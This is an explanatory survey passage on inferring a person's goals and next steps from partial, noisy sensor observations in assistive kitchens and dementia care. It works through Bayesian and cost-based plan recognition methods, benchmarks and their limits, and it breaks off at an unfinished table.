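# Inferring a person's goal and next steps from partial observations in assistive robotics and kitchens

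## What an assistive agent sees and what it has to infer

Goal recognition means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from some of their actions. It belongs to a field of artificial intelligence that dates from the late 1970s and is now used in smart homes, human-robot collaboration and care for elderly people. The observer may be a home robot, a set of kitchen sensors or a program on a wearable device. It sees only part of the person's behaviour and has to infer the rest early enough to help.

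An assistive agent in a kitchen with a few sensors might detect a cupboard door opening, the tap running for several seconds, and a ring on the hob turning on. The person may have filled a pot to cook pasta or a stovetop kettle to make tea. They may also have rinsed a pan and put it on the heat, still wet, to deep-fry chips, in which case the water will turn to steam under the hot oil and throw the oil out of the pan. Better sensors on the cupboard, tap and hob would not identify the person's goal, because the same early steps serve several goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which is a step towards both a frittata and a soufflé.

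### Activities, goals, plans and unsafe paths

Researchers once used "plan recognition" for at least three different problems. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), defines each by its inputs and outputs. Activity recognition takes a noisy stream of sensor readings and labels each stretch of it, for example "filling a pot". Goal recognition takes an ordered sequence of such labels and returns the goal, often with a probability. Plan recognition takes the same sequence and returns a structure containing the steps already done, the steps still to come and usually the goal. Given observations $o$, the three tasks amount to estimating $P(a \mid o)$ for an activity $a$, $P(G \mid o)$ for a goal $G$ and $P(\pi \mid o)$ for a complete plan $\pi$. Many papers also use the term "intent recognition", which the tutorial advises against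 because laypeople, philosophers and the military all mean different things by it.

Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) point out in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* that activity recognition concerns the present, whereas a goal implies actions that have not happened yet. Whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on the level of description. For someone opening the front door on the way to buy bread, going to the bakery is the goal of opening the door, but it is also an action toward getting bread. Van-Horenbeke and Peer also note that goal recognition alone may be better when speed matters and the detailed plan does not.

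For an assistant, the detail often does matter. Pattison, Long and Geib (2011), in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Goal, Activity and Plan Recognition*, reported a panel's proposal to score recognition programs on the next action, the final goal and the whole plan. None of these is quite the same as predicting an unsafe path, meaning a course of action that leads through a hazard or into a state from which the person can no longer reach the goal. An observer that correctly predicts "they will reach for the oil" has the next step right and may still miss the danger, since reaching for a bottle harms nobody. The harm comes later, when the wet pan is hot. It can also happen that the observer is sure of the danger and unsure of the goal, because every goal it still considers takes the person through the same hazard. What the observer needs is the total probability of the plans that go wrong:

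$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid o) = \sum_{\pi\ \text{unsafe}} P(\pi \mid o)$$

### What the observer misses, and what the person misses

"Partial observation" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

The observer misses some actions, for example because a camera faces the wrong way or a drawer has no sensor. Observability is the share of a person's actions that the observer sees. To fill the gaps, the observer can consider complete plans that contain the observed steps in the right order. In a paper in the volume edited by Pattison and colleagues, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner note that if an action is always detected when it happens, its absence from the record rules out every plan that would already have included it.

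Sensors can also be wrong, and a sensor's reliability is the probability that it reports the true state. A reading from an unreliable sensor makes a plan more or less probable but cannot rule it in or out, so the observer has to weigh how often the sensor would produce that reading if the plan were under way.

In the remaining case, the observer knows something that the person does not, and the person has a false belief about the scene. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that deals with such beliefs. In its example, David cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is. The robot stays silent until the mistake holds him up, then fetches the apple from the refrigerator. An observer in this position has to track both the kitchen as David believes it to be, to predict his next steps, and the kitchen as it is, to judge whether those steps will work. If it tracked only the real kitchen,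 it would expect him to walk straight to the refrigerator. A later section applies the same distinction to a person who walks towards an oil spill they have not noticed.

### A planning model

To reason about what a person might do next, the observer needs a description of what they can do. A planning model supplies one. It consists of states, actions with preconditions and effects, an initial state and a goal. A state is a list of facts that hold at one moment. An action is available when its preconditions hold, and it changes the state by its effects. Filling a pot might look like this:

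```
fill(pot)
  preconditions:  at(person, sink), holding(person, pot), empty(pot)
  effects:        has_water(pot), not empty(pot)
  cost:           1
```

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds, such as `cooked(pasta)`. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The person at the hob must have carried out some such sequence, and the observer can reconstruct parts of it from the actions' preconditions. For example, if the pot has water in it, someone was at the sink.

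*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) follows a 2009 formulation by Ramírez and Geffner, which turns this description into a goal recognition task with two changes. A set of candidate goals replaces the single goal, and the observer receives a sequence of observations. Exactly one candidate is correct, and the observer does not know which. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) adds that the candidates must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. That requirement is hard to meet in a real kitchen, where people make tea while the pasta boils. Mirsky and colleagues still list recognizing multiple goals in one person as an open challenge.

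### Bayes' rule, first for a tap and then for goals

Bayes' rule tells the observer how far to shift its opinion when evidence arrives. The simplest case is a single sensor. Suppose that a tap is on 10% of the time and that its sensor is 90% reliable, whether the tap is on or off. The sensor now reports "on". Out of 1,000 such moments, the tap is on in 100, and the sensor reports 90 of them correctly. It is off in 900, and the sensor wrongly reports "on" in 90 of those. So

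$$P(\text{on} \mid \text{"on"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

If a tap is on 10% of the time and a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time, an "on" report means there is a 50% chance that the tap is on. A second "on" report raises the probability to 90% if the sensor's errors are independent. But if a stuck contact caused the first false report, it will also cause the second, so the second report adds no evidence that the tap is on.

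For goals the rule has the same form:

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\, P(O \mid G)\, P(G)$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observation. $P(O \mid G)$ is the likelihood, the probability of these observations if the person has that goal, and $\alpha$ scales the results to add up to one. The table applies the rule to the kitchen scene with invented numbers. The person usually cooks pasta or makes tea, and few people rinse a pan just before they fry in it. After the cupboard, the tap and the hob, the observer sees the person pick up a bottle of oil.

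| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of cupboard, tap, hob | Probability after these | Likelihood of taking the oil | Probability after the oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.50 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Tea | 0.40 | 0.6 | 42% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Chips in a wet pan | 0.10 | 0.3 | 5% | 0.90 | 30% |

The oil makes pasta more probable, mainly because it nearly rules out tea. It also multiplies the probability of the dangerous option by nearly six. A program that returns only the most probable goal would return "pasta" both times and miss the increased risk, so an assistant should keep the whole distribution.

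### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody can specify by hand the probability of every sequence of observations under every goal. Researchers usually assume instead that people tend to act efficiently toward their goals, and calculate the likelihoods from that assumption. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning, because the observer reverses a planner's reasoning to get from actions back to goals.

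People do not always take the cheapest route, so the assumption has to leave room for error. The noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, holds that people usually choose cheaper plans, with probability falling exponentially as cost rises. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) gives it as

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{-\beta\, C(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a course of action, $C(\tau)$ is its cost and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the cheaper option. Say that a pot in the near cupboard costs 3 units of effort and an equally good pot in the far cupboard costs 5. With $\beta = 0$ the model predicts an even split. With $\beta = 1$ the person takes the near pot 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ more than 99%. If the person nevertheless walks to the far cupboard, the observer should start to favour goals for which that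 walk is no detour, perhaps because the kettle is in there.

The same calculation works one step at a time. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses it for a robot whose human partner walks from task to task. A step closer to a task is more probable if that task is the person's goal, so the robot can update its estimate after each new position and take the most probable task as the person's intent.

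One of the model's known defects is that it counts options without regard to how similar they are. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can go left or right by equally good routes. With one route listed on each side, the model gives each side a probability of 50%. If the model lists three nearly identical routes on the right, each of the four routes gets 25%, so the predicted chance of going left drops to 25% even though nothing about the person has changed. In a kitchen, the prediction could likewise shift with the number of ways the designer happened to list for making pasta.

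A deeper objection is that human error is not random noise around the best plan. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that treating error as noise has reasonable justifications, for instance that finding the best option takes effort, but argues that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. This worry seems right to me for assistance in particular, because an assistive agent is meant to help with people's lapses.

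Someone who forgets to turn off the hob is likely to forget again, and a model that treats each lapse as an independent random event will underestimate the chance of another.

### Beliefs and hidden states

A belief, in the technical sense, is the observer's probability distribution over what it cannot see, such as the person's goal or whether the tap is on. A POMDP, short for partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. It specifies the possible states, an initial belief, the available actions and their costs, the probability $P_a(s \mid s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s'$ to state $s$, and the probability $Q_a(o \mid s)$ of observing $o$ on arrival in $s$. After each action and observation, the belief $b$ changes to

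$$b'(s) \propto Q_a(o \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_a(s \mid s')\, b(s')$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, and multiplying by the factor in front adjusts that prediction for the new evidence, as in the tap example. An assistant might choose between waiting, asking and warning, and the best choice depends on the whole belief.

The person can also have incomplete information. In their 2011 paper, Ramírez and Geffner imagine someone who is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When an item is in the drawer they open, the person overlooks it one time in five. The observer sees them open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, but not what happens in between. With priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both,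 the method gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Drawer 1 is a poor place to start looking for B, and returning to it makes sense if the person suspects that they overlooked A the first time.

Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on a simulated kitchen with five possible dishes, where the cook has to search two cupboards for ingredients. The method identified the right dish 73% of the time when it saw 30% of the actions (about four per sequence), 85% when it saw 50%, and 95% when it saw 70%. The paper's accuracy scores are higher, at 0.86, 0.93 and 0.98, but they also count each wrong dish the program rejects as a correct answer, so a program that rejected all five dishes would score 0.80. The simulated cooks always took the action that looked best to them, which suits a method that assumes near-rational behaviour. Each sequence took about 95 seconds to process, which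 is a long time when someone is cooking.

### Plan libraries and the plans nobody listed

Early systems used a plan library instead of a planning model. The library was a hand-written collection of the plans a person might follow, usually arranged as a hierarchy with goals at the top and observable actions at the bottom. To recognize a person's plan, the systems looked for plans in the library that matched the observations.

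Cooking was one of the first test cases. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) describes a small library of pasta dishes, sauces, a chicken dish and washing up. If an observer learns that a cook is making spaghetti, the dish could be spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto. If it also learns that the cook is making marinara sauce, that sauce could be for spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. If both observations belong to a single dish, it must be spaghetti marinara. The observer can identify the dish and predict later steps, such as boiling the noodles, without seeing every action.

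These conclusions depend on the library being complete. In Kautz's library, boiling occurs only as a step in making pasta, so an observer who sees someone boil water for tea would wrongly conclude, with logical certainty, that they are making a pasta dish. Kautz acknowledged this limit and accepted it because a program that could assemble new plans would face an infinite number of them. The theory also covered only plans without errors, which excludes the case of the wet pan.

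Later systems attached probabilities to the plans in a library, which helped when several plans fitted the evidence. They still could not recognise plans missing from the library, and libraries were laborious to write. At the 2011 workshop, many participants worried about the work of producing even a few for a competition. Ramírez and Geffner had by then proposed replacing the library with a planner that generates plans from a model, so that the designer lists actions and goals instead of whole plans. An observer can then recognise a wider range of behaviour, but Van-Horenbeke and Peer caution that plans outside the modelled domain remain unrecognisable. For example, if the model does not represent whether a pan is wet, the planner cannot generate a plan that depends on it.

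## Inferring a goal by comparing the costs of plans

A planner is a program that uses a planning model to search for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how an observer can use a planner to recognise goals. For each goal the person might have, the planner calculates how much the observed actions would add to the cost of reaching it. Filling a kettle is part of the lowest-cost plan for making tea but is wasted effort for washing up, so an observer who sees it should favour tea. Many later recognisers use this comparison, including a failure predictor described in a later section.

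### Plans that contain the observations

The 2009 method accepts a goal only if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains every observed action in the observed order. Other actions may come in between, so the observer doesn't have to see every action. For example, the plan *a, b, c, d, e, a* matches the observations *b, d, a* but not *b, d, c*, because *c* comes before *d* in the plan.

Ordinary planners do not accept observations as input, so the observer has to write them into the planning model. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), do this with one new fact per observed action. Suppose the observer has seen someone open a cupboard and, some time later, turn on the tap:

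```
open(cupboard)   extra effect:  seen_1
turn_on(tap)     extra effect:  seen_2, if seen_1 already holds
```

If the planner must reach both `made(tea)` and `seen_2`, it can only return tea plans in which the person opens the cupboard and later turns on the tap. If it must reach `made(tea)` while `seen_2` stays false, it can only return plans that omit one of these actions or reverse their order.

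For each possible goal, the 2009 test compares the cost of the lowest-cost plan with that of the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations. It accepts the goal if the two costs are equal. A single unnecessary step can therefore make the test reject every goal, including the one the person is pursuing. In an example from the 2010 paper, someone takes a crooked path across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations. No shortest route to any of the six contains that path, so the 2009 test would reject them all.

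### Turning a cost difference into a probability

The 2010 method replaces the test with a probability. It needs two costs for each goal $G$: $c(G,O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations $O$, and $c(G,\overline{O})$, the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Their difference is

$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\overline{O})$$

Under the noisy-rational model, these plans have weights of $e^{-\beta c(G,O)}$ and $e^{-\beta c(G,\overline{O})}$. Dividing the weight of the plan with the observations by the sum of both weights gives the likelihood:

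$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G,O)}}$$

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the goal's prior probability. If the minimum cost of reaching the goal is the same with or without the observed actions, the likelihood is 0.5. If the person cannot reach the goal without those actions, the cost of avoiding them is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

Suppose that the person fills a kettle and that every action costs 1. The cheapest tea plan with this action costs 6. Without it, the person has to boil the water in a pan, which brings the cost to 8. Washing up costs 7, or 9 if the person also fills the kettle and puts it back. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the method gives:

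| Goal | Cost with filling the kettle | Cost without | Difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Washing up | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The likelihoods add up to one here, so the scaling changes nothing. The probability of tea depends heavily on $\beta$, rising from 55% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 98% at $\beta = 2$. It also depends on the priors. If the person washes up four times as often as they make tea, the probability of tea at $\beta = 1$ drops from 88% to 65%.

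The planner also returns the plans themselves. The lowest-cost tea plan that includes filling the kettle also lists the remaining steps, such as switching it on and fetching a mug, so the observer gets a forecast of the next actions without further planning. However, this gives only one forecast per goal, and the person may do the same things in a different order.

Considering only the lowest-cost plans also distorts the likelihood. The probability of the observations under a goal is a sum over all the plans that contain them. Ramírez and Geffner replace each sum with its largest term, which they describe as reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones. Suppose someone making tea can choose from four mugs on the same shelf and takes the red one. The lowest-cost plan with the red mug costs the same as the lowest-cost plan without it, so the method gives this choice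 a probability of 50% instead of the correct 25%.

### How well it worked in the first experiments

In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner tested the strict method on 2,447 problems from four domains: spelling words with blocks, walking through a network of rooms, carrying keys and delivering packages. They took the observations from optimal plans, so the true goal would always pass. The main difficulty was time, since the exact calculation took 20 to 24 minutes per problem with about 20 candidate words. A rough estimate of plan costs, made without search, took less than a second, and the goals it selected overlapped with the exact answer by 74% to 100% on average.

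For their 2010 experiments, Ramírez and Geffner added a kitchen, which they built by hand from a plan library in Wu and colleagues' 2007 work on recognising activities from the objects people use. The candidate goals are making breakfast, lunch and dinner. The observer can see the person take any of 32 objects or use any of four appliances, but cannot see 27 higher-level actions such as making cereal. The simulated cooks did not always follow the lowest-cost plan. Each row of the table averages 15 problems.

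| Actions observed | True meal ranked first, including ties | Average number of meals in first place | Time with an optimal planner | Time with a fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 1.25 | 78 s | 1.6 s |
| 30% | 93% | 1.21 | 145 s | 0.7 s |
| 50% | 100% | 1.33 | 219 s | 0.7 s |
| 70% | 100% | 1.20 | 246 s | 0.7 s |
| 100% | 100% | 1.47 | 488 s | 0.8 s |

The optimal plans have about 11 actions, so 10% of a plan is roughly one action. One action can be enough because many objects are used in only one or two of the meals. But the success rates count ties as successes, and ties are common even when the observer has seen every available action. A robot that had to choose one meal would have a lower success rate than the table shows.

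The fast planner achieved the same success rates in the kitchen, with slightly more ties. It did much worse on the word-spelling problems, where it never ranked the true word first with 10% of the actions visible, and did so 73% of the time with all of them visible. The optimal planner ranked the true word first 100% of the time in both cases. A recogniser that subtracts one cost from another is sensitive to errors in either, since an overestimate of two steps is enough to turn a difference of −1 into +1.

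### When the person has to search

The cost comparison assumes that actions always work and that the person and the observer both know the initial state. In 2011 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, relaxed these assumptions with a method that simulates the person. For each goal $G$, a planner first calculates $Q_G(a,b)$, the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person takes action $a$ when they have information $b$. The simulated person then chooses actions with probability

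$$P(a \mid b, G) \propto e^{-\beta Q_G(a,b)}$$

After $m$ simulated runs, the observer counts the $m_O$ runs that contain the observed actions in the right order and uses $m_O/m$ as the likelihood. This also corrects the error with the mugs, because about a quarter of the simulated tea-makers would take the red one.

The method performed well with at least 1,000 runs per goal, and the reported results use 10,000. For the search through three drawers described earlier, this version of the paper gives probabilities of 0.53 for item A, 0.31 for item B and 0.16 for both. Item A is the most likely goal, as in the workshop version, but item B is now second instead of last.

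Ramírez and Geffner still assume that the observer knows what information the person starts with. They suggest, but do not test, that the observer could list several possibilities for this information, give each a prior probability, and infer it together with the person's goal. An assistant would need something like this to tell whether someone walking towards a spill knows about it.

### A cheaper calculation for people who are walking

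An observer who only wants to know where someone is going can do far less work. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, start by replacing the cost of the cheapest plan *without* the observations with the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind, as in the 2009 test:

$$\Delta_1(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G)$$

The term $c(G)$ does not depend on the observations, so the observer can calculate it once and store it. Masters and Sardina prove that $\Delta_1$ equals the original difference unless every optimal plan for the goal contains the observations. The tea example is an exception because the optimal tea plan includes filling the kettle. $\Delta_1$ is therefore 0 instead of −2, and the probability of tea falls from 88% to 81%. The ranking of goals stays the same here, and can change only if the observations are also part of an optimal plan for another goal.

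For walking, they simplify the calculation again. The cheapest route through the observed positions has a part from the start to the person's current position and a part from there to the destination. The part already walked is the same for every destination, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. With $s$ as the starting point, $n$ as the current position and $d$ as the length of the shortest route, this leaves

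$$\Delta_2(G,n) = d(n,G) - d(s,G)$$

Suppose a person enters a kitchen through a door 5 metres from the sink and 6 metres from the fridge, and is now 4 metres from the sink and 3 metres from the fridge. Subtracting the starting distance from the current distance gives −1 for the sink and −3 for the fridge, so the fridge is more probable. The ranking doesn't depend on the route taken, which is also a weakness because it treats someone who walked straight to this point the same as someone who wandered around the room first.

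If only the ranking matters, the observer can even decide in advance where one destination will take the lead. With equal priors, $a$ as the distance from the start to the destination, $b$ as the distance from the start to its rival and $c$ as the distance between the two, the destination is the most probable one everywhere within a radius of

$$r = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

If the sink and fridge are 5 metres apart, the radius is 3 metres around the fridge and 2 metres around the sink. With more than two destinations, the observer calculates each destination's radius against every rival and uses the smallest.

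On 540 problems in maps of connected rooms, the original formula took from 58 seconds to more than the three-minute limit, depending on the conditions. The formula with $\Delta_1$ took 3 to 7 seconds, and the one with $\Delta_2$ took about 3. Using $\Delta_2$ keeps the ranking of the goals but changes their probabilities. If the person in the kitchen walked straight from the door, $\Delta_1$ gives the fridge 81% at $\beta = 1$, while $\Delta_2$ gives it only 57%. In some conditions on Masters and Sardina's room maps, the target's probability differed from the original formula's by an average of as much as 0.49. Adding a constant to every cost difference reduced this error to about 0.05 or less. An assistant that acts only above a set confidence level would need that correction.

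These experiments also show how much the choice of $\beta$ depends on the units of cost. With routes several hundred steps long, $\beta = 1$ gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while $\beta = 0.01$ made all the goals almost equally likely, so Masters and Sardina settled on 0.1.

The single-position shortcut does not work for cooking because a cook's position, unlike a walker's, does not capture everything that matters about their progress. For example, two people may be standing at the same hob, one with a dry pan and the other with a wet one.

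### Counting landmarks instead of planning

A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi proposed in 2017 that a recogniser could extract each goal's landmarks in advance and then check them off as observations arrive. The simplest score is

$$\text{score}(G) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ achieved so far}}{\text{all landmarks of } G}$$

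Harman, Chintamani and Simoens describe an example from the kitchen benchmark in *Action trees for scalable goal recognition in robotic applications*. To pack lunch, a person must take the lunch bag and make either a cheese sandwich or a peanut butter sandwich. Suppose that both sandwiches need bread and a plate. Lunch then has four landmarks: taking the bag, taking the bread, taking the plate and packing the lunch. Suppose also that a breakfast of toast and tea has five: taking the bread, toasting it, taking a mug, boiling water and serving.

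If the person takes the bread, lunch scores 1/4 and breakfast 1/5. Lunch leads only because it has fewer landmarks, since the bread is necessary for both meals. When the person takes the lunch bag, lunch rises to 2/4, and its lead now reflects evidence for lunch. Taking the cheese then changes neither score, because the person could have made lunch with peanut butter, so cheese is not a landmark. An observer who compared the costs of plans would count the cheese as evidence for lunch if taking it was a detour from making breakfast.

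Landmark scoring is fast because it needs no planner once observations start to arrive. Harman and colleagues ran it on 6,313 problems from 15 domains, and it averaged 1.24 seconds per problem. In the kitchen, with only 10% of the actions visible, it returned all three meals every time, so its answer always included the true one. This is probably because the meals can be made in so many ways that few facts are common to every plan, which leaves the scores tied. Harman and colleagues' own method, which arranges the actions in a tree of alternatives and requirements, always returned one meal and was right 80% of the time.

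### Benchmarks that planners wrote

Most later recognisers were developed on the 2010 problems or on a larger collection derived from them. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) points out that planners of one broad type generated the plans in these collections. The collections typically represent each goal by a single plan, so a recogniser can do well on them by handling the kind of plan that such a planner produces, which people have no reason to follow.

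*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* measures the problem by generating five plans for each goal, hiding some of the actions and counting how many of the five plans a landmark recogniser matches to the right goal. In one example, the goal was to stack four lettered blocks, and half of the actions were visible. The recogniser identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

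Across the whole dataset, the recogniser's precision, the share of its selected goals that were correct, was 81% with 10% of the actions visible, 91% with half visible, and 95% with all visible. When an answer counted only if the recogniser got all five plans right, precision fell to 13%, 54% and 93%, respectively.

Planner bias is probably not the whole explanation. A recogniser with an independent 81% chance of being right on each plan would get all five right only 35% of the time. The experiment also hid a different random selection of actions in each plan, so some failures may be due to which actions remained visible. The small drop at full visibility suggests that the recogniser can handle unfamiliar plans when every action is visible. For a home robot that observes one action in ten, a high score on the older benchmarks is still weak evidence that it will recognise the goal of a person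 who does things their own way.

### People with habits

Habits, like the lapses discussed earlier, affect behaviour in regular ways that plan costs don't capture. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who can walk to the grocery by going north then east, or east then north. Both routes take the same time, but the person always goes north first to pass through a park. If they set off east one morning, they are probably going to work. A recogniser that uses only costs would give the grocery and the workplace similar probabilities.

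GRAIL learns such habits from examples. For each goal, it trains a policy $\pi_g$, a rule that maps each state to an action, to imitate recorded behaviour. When a new person-like sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ arrives, GRAIL scores each goal by how closely its policy would have matched the actions:

$$\text{score}(g) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The inferred goal is the one with the highest score. This requires no planner, and the simplest version trains in about 5 seconds per goal in a small grid world.

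Elhadad and colleagues first tested GRAIL on a simulated walker with two possible destinations and a fixed preference among equally short routes. With 20% to 40% of the walk visible, GRAIL identified every destination correctly. A recogniser called GRAQL, which learns optimal behaviour by trial and error, did no better than chance. But the task was easy for anyone who had seen the earlier walks, because the walker set off north for one destination and east for the other.

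A harder test added pointless turns to the walker's movements. With six destinations and 30% of the walk visible, the versions of GRAIL had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.57 for GRAQL. With two destinations and 10% visible, GRAQL scored 0.83 and the best version of GRAIL scored 0.80. GRAQL also did better in several of the comparisons in which the walker behaved optimally, as expected of a method that assumes optimal behaviour.

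The evidence for GRAIL comes from simulated walkers and a simulated robot arm, and the extra turns in the test walks followed the same pattern as those in the training walks. Elhadad and colleagues did not compare GRAIL with the cost-difference method itself. Still, GRAIL needed only seven examples per goal in the grid world, and a home robot could plausibly record a person making breakfast seven times. Few households could supply seven recordings of an accident, such as someone frying chips in a wet pan.

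### Missing goals and wrong models

All of these methods choose from a list of goals. If someone fills the kettle to water a plant, and watering plants is not on the list, tea still gets a probability of 88% in the example above. The error can't be detected from the posterior, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one.

The observer can detect that a person's actions fit neither goal by checking the likelihoods before scaling them. Suppose the cost differences are 3 for tea and 5 for washing up. The likelihoods are then 0.047 and 0.007, but the posteriors are again 88% and 12%. An assistant that used only the posteriors could not tell this case from the one in which the person's actions fit tea well.

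Errors in the action model can be just as misleading. Suppose the kettle is broken, and the person knows this but the model does not include it. The person fills a pan to boil water for tea. In the model, making tea costs 8 with the pan and 6 with the kettle, so the likelihood of filling the pan is 0.12. In reality the pan is the only way to make tea, so the likelihood should be 1. The observer therefore counts an efficient action as evidence against the person's true goal.

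Even a harmless extra action can mislead a recogniser that tries to explain every action it observes. Zhang, Ip and colleagues show this in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) with a recogniser that Höller and colleagues built in 2018. It uses a hierarchical task network, a tree that breaks a task such as making soup into subtasks and finally into single actions. Given the actions for spaghetti carbonara, it correctly identified the dish. When Zhang and colleagues inserted one action in which the cook added milk to another pot, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted one in which the cook added spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation.

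### Probabilities for hierarchical tasks

Zhang and colleagues replace the older recogniser's yes-or-no answer with a probability. Their model assumes that a person chooses how to break the task down, usually preferring lower-cost options, then orders the resulting actions by picking at random from those currently possible. The observer sees some of the actions up to an unknown point in the plan. The method estimates the likelihood by dividing the probability of a plan that contains the observations by that of a plan that need not contain them. This comparison resembles Masters and Sardina's $\Delta_1$, but the probabilities reflect how the task breaks down as well as its cost.

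In principle, this model can treat the milk as an irrelevant extra action and still give carbonara a positive probability. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy. They had no such planner, so they have not shown it in practice.

They tested the method on meals of up to three courses, chosen from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which gives more than 1,000 possible menus, compared with three meals in the 2010 kitchen. To save time, the planner first produces a shortlist of up to five menus that fit the observations with low-cost plans, and the method calculates probabilities only for those. The table gives the share of cases in which each method's first choice was correct when the observer saw every action up to a given point. The "cost formula" ranks the same shortlist by cost difference alone.

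| Share of the plan seen | Hierarchical model | Cost formula | Höller and colleagues' recogniser | True menu on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 100% |

The hierarchical model is better early in the meal, when help would be most useful, but even then it usually chooses the wrong menu. At 20%, the main obstacle is that the shortlist omits the true menu in more than three quarters of cases, and later calculations cannot restore it. The method also takes 24 seconds per problem on average, compared with 5 seconds for the older recogniser.

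From 60% onwards, the cost formula does better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose simulated cooks follow the lowest-cost plan because a planner generated their actions. A method that assumes people minimise cost has an advantage on such data, but might lose it with real cooks.

Missing observations also reduce the hierarchical model's early advantage. When Zhang and colleagues removed a random fifth of the actions, the model's first choice was correct 4.9% of the time at the 20% point, compared with 3.9% for the cost formula. By the 40% point, the cost formula was ahead, 29.3% to 21.8%.

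## Following household tasks through missing and unreliable sensors

The recognisers described so far start from a list of actions that may be incomplete but is usually accurate. Home sensors instead produce readings such as "tap on" or "cupboard open", some of them false, so the observer first has to work out what the person did. Much of the research on this problem aims to help people with dementia finish everyday tasks without a carer present.

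*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2010) describes an early system that followed handwashing using only a camera. The system tracked the person's hands and the towel, and a POMDP chose between a spoken prompt, a visual prompt and a call to a human caregiver. It also estimated how aware and how responsive the person was. Someone who has ignored several prompts probably needs the caregiver, while someone who knows the next step and has merely paused may need no help.

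*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes a forerunner of this system and argues that an assistant has to suit the individual's needs and preferences. Professional caregivers judged the forerunner's prompting policies useful. But both versions covered a single task. Idrees, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback*, point out that the 2010 system could not follow several tasks at once or a person who went back over earlier steps.

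### Three explanations for a running tap

Wang and Hoey's *Hierarchical Task Recognition and Planning in Smart Homes with Partial Observability* (2017) addresses both problems. Their example is Helen, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and difficulty washing her hands, making tea and making coffee in the kitchen. She might forget the soap, leave the tap running or rinse her hands repeatedly. The assistant has to recognise which task she is doing and remind her of the next step when she goes wrong.

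The algorithm relies on a hand-written hierarchical task network. In outline, it looks like this:

```
wash hands
  turn on tap, use soap, rinse, turn off tap, dry hands

make tea
  prepare hot water
    add water:   turn on tap, fill kettle, turn off tap
    heat water:  switch kettle on, switch kettle off
  get cup, add tea, add hot water, drink

make coffee
  prepare hot water (as for tea)
  get cup, add coffee, add hot water, drink
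```

Tasks and steps have preconditions, as in a planning model. For example, if the kettle already contains water, Helen can go straight to heating it.

The algorithm keeps a set of competing explanations of what the sensors have reported. Each explanation contains the tasks in progress, how far each one has got, the steps that could come next and a probability. In Wang and Hoey's example, the three tasks start out equally likely, and then the tap sensor changes to "on":

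| Explanation | Probability after the reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
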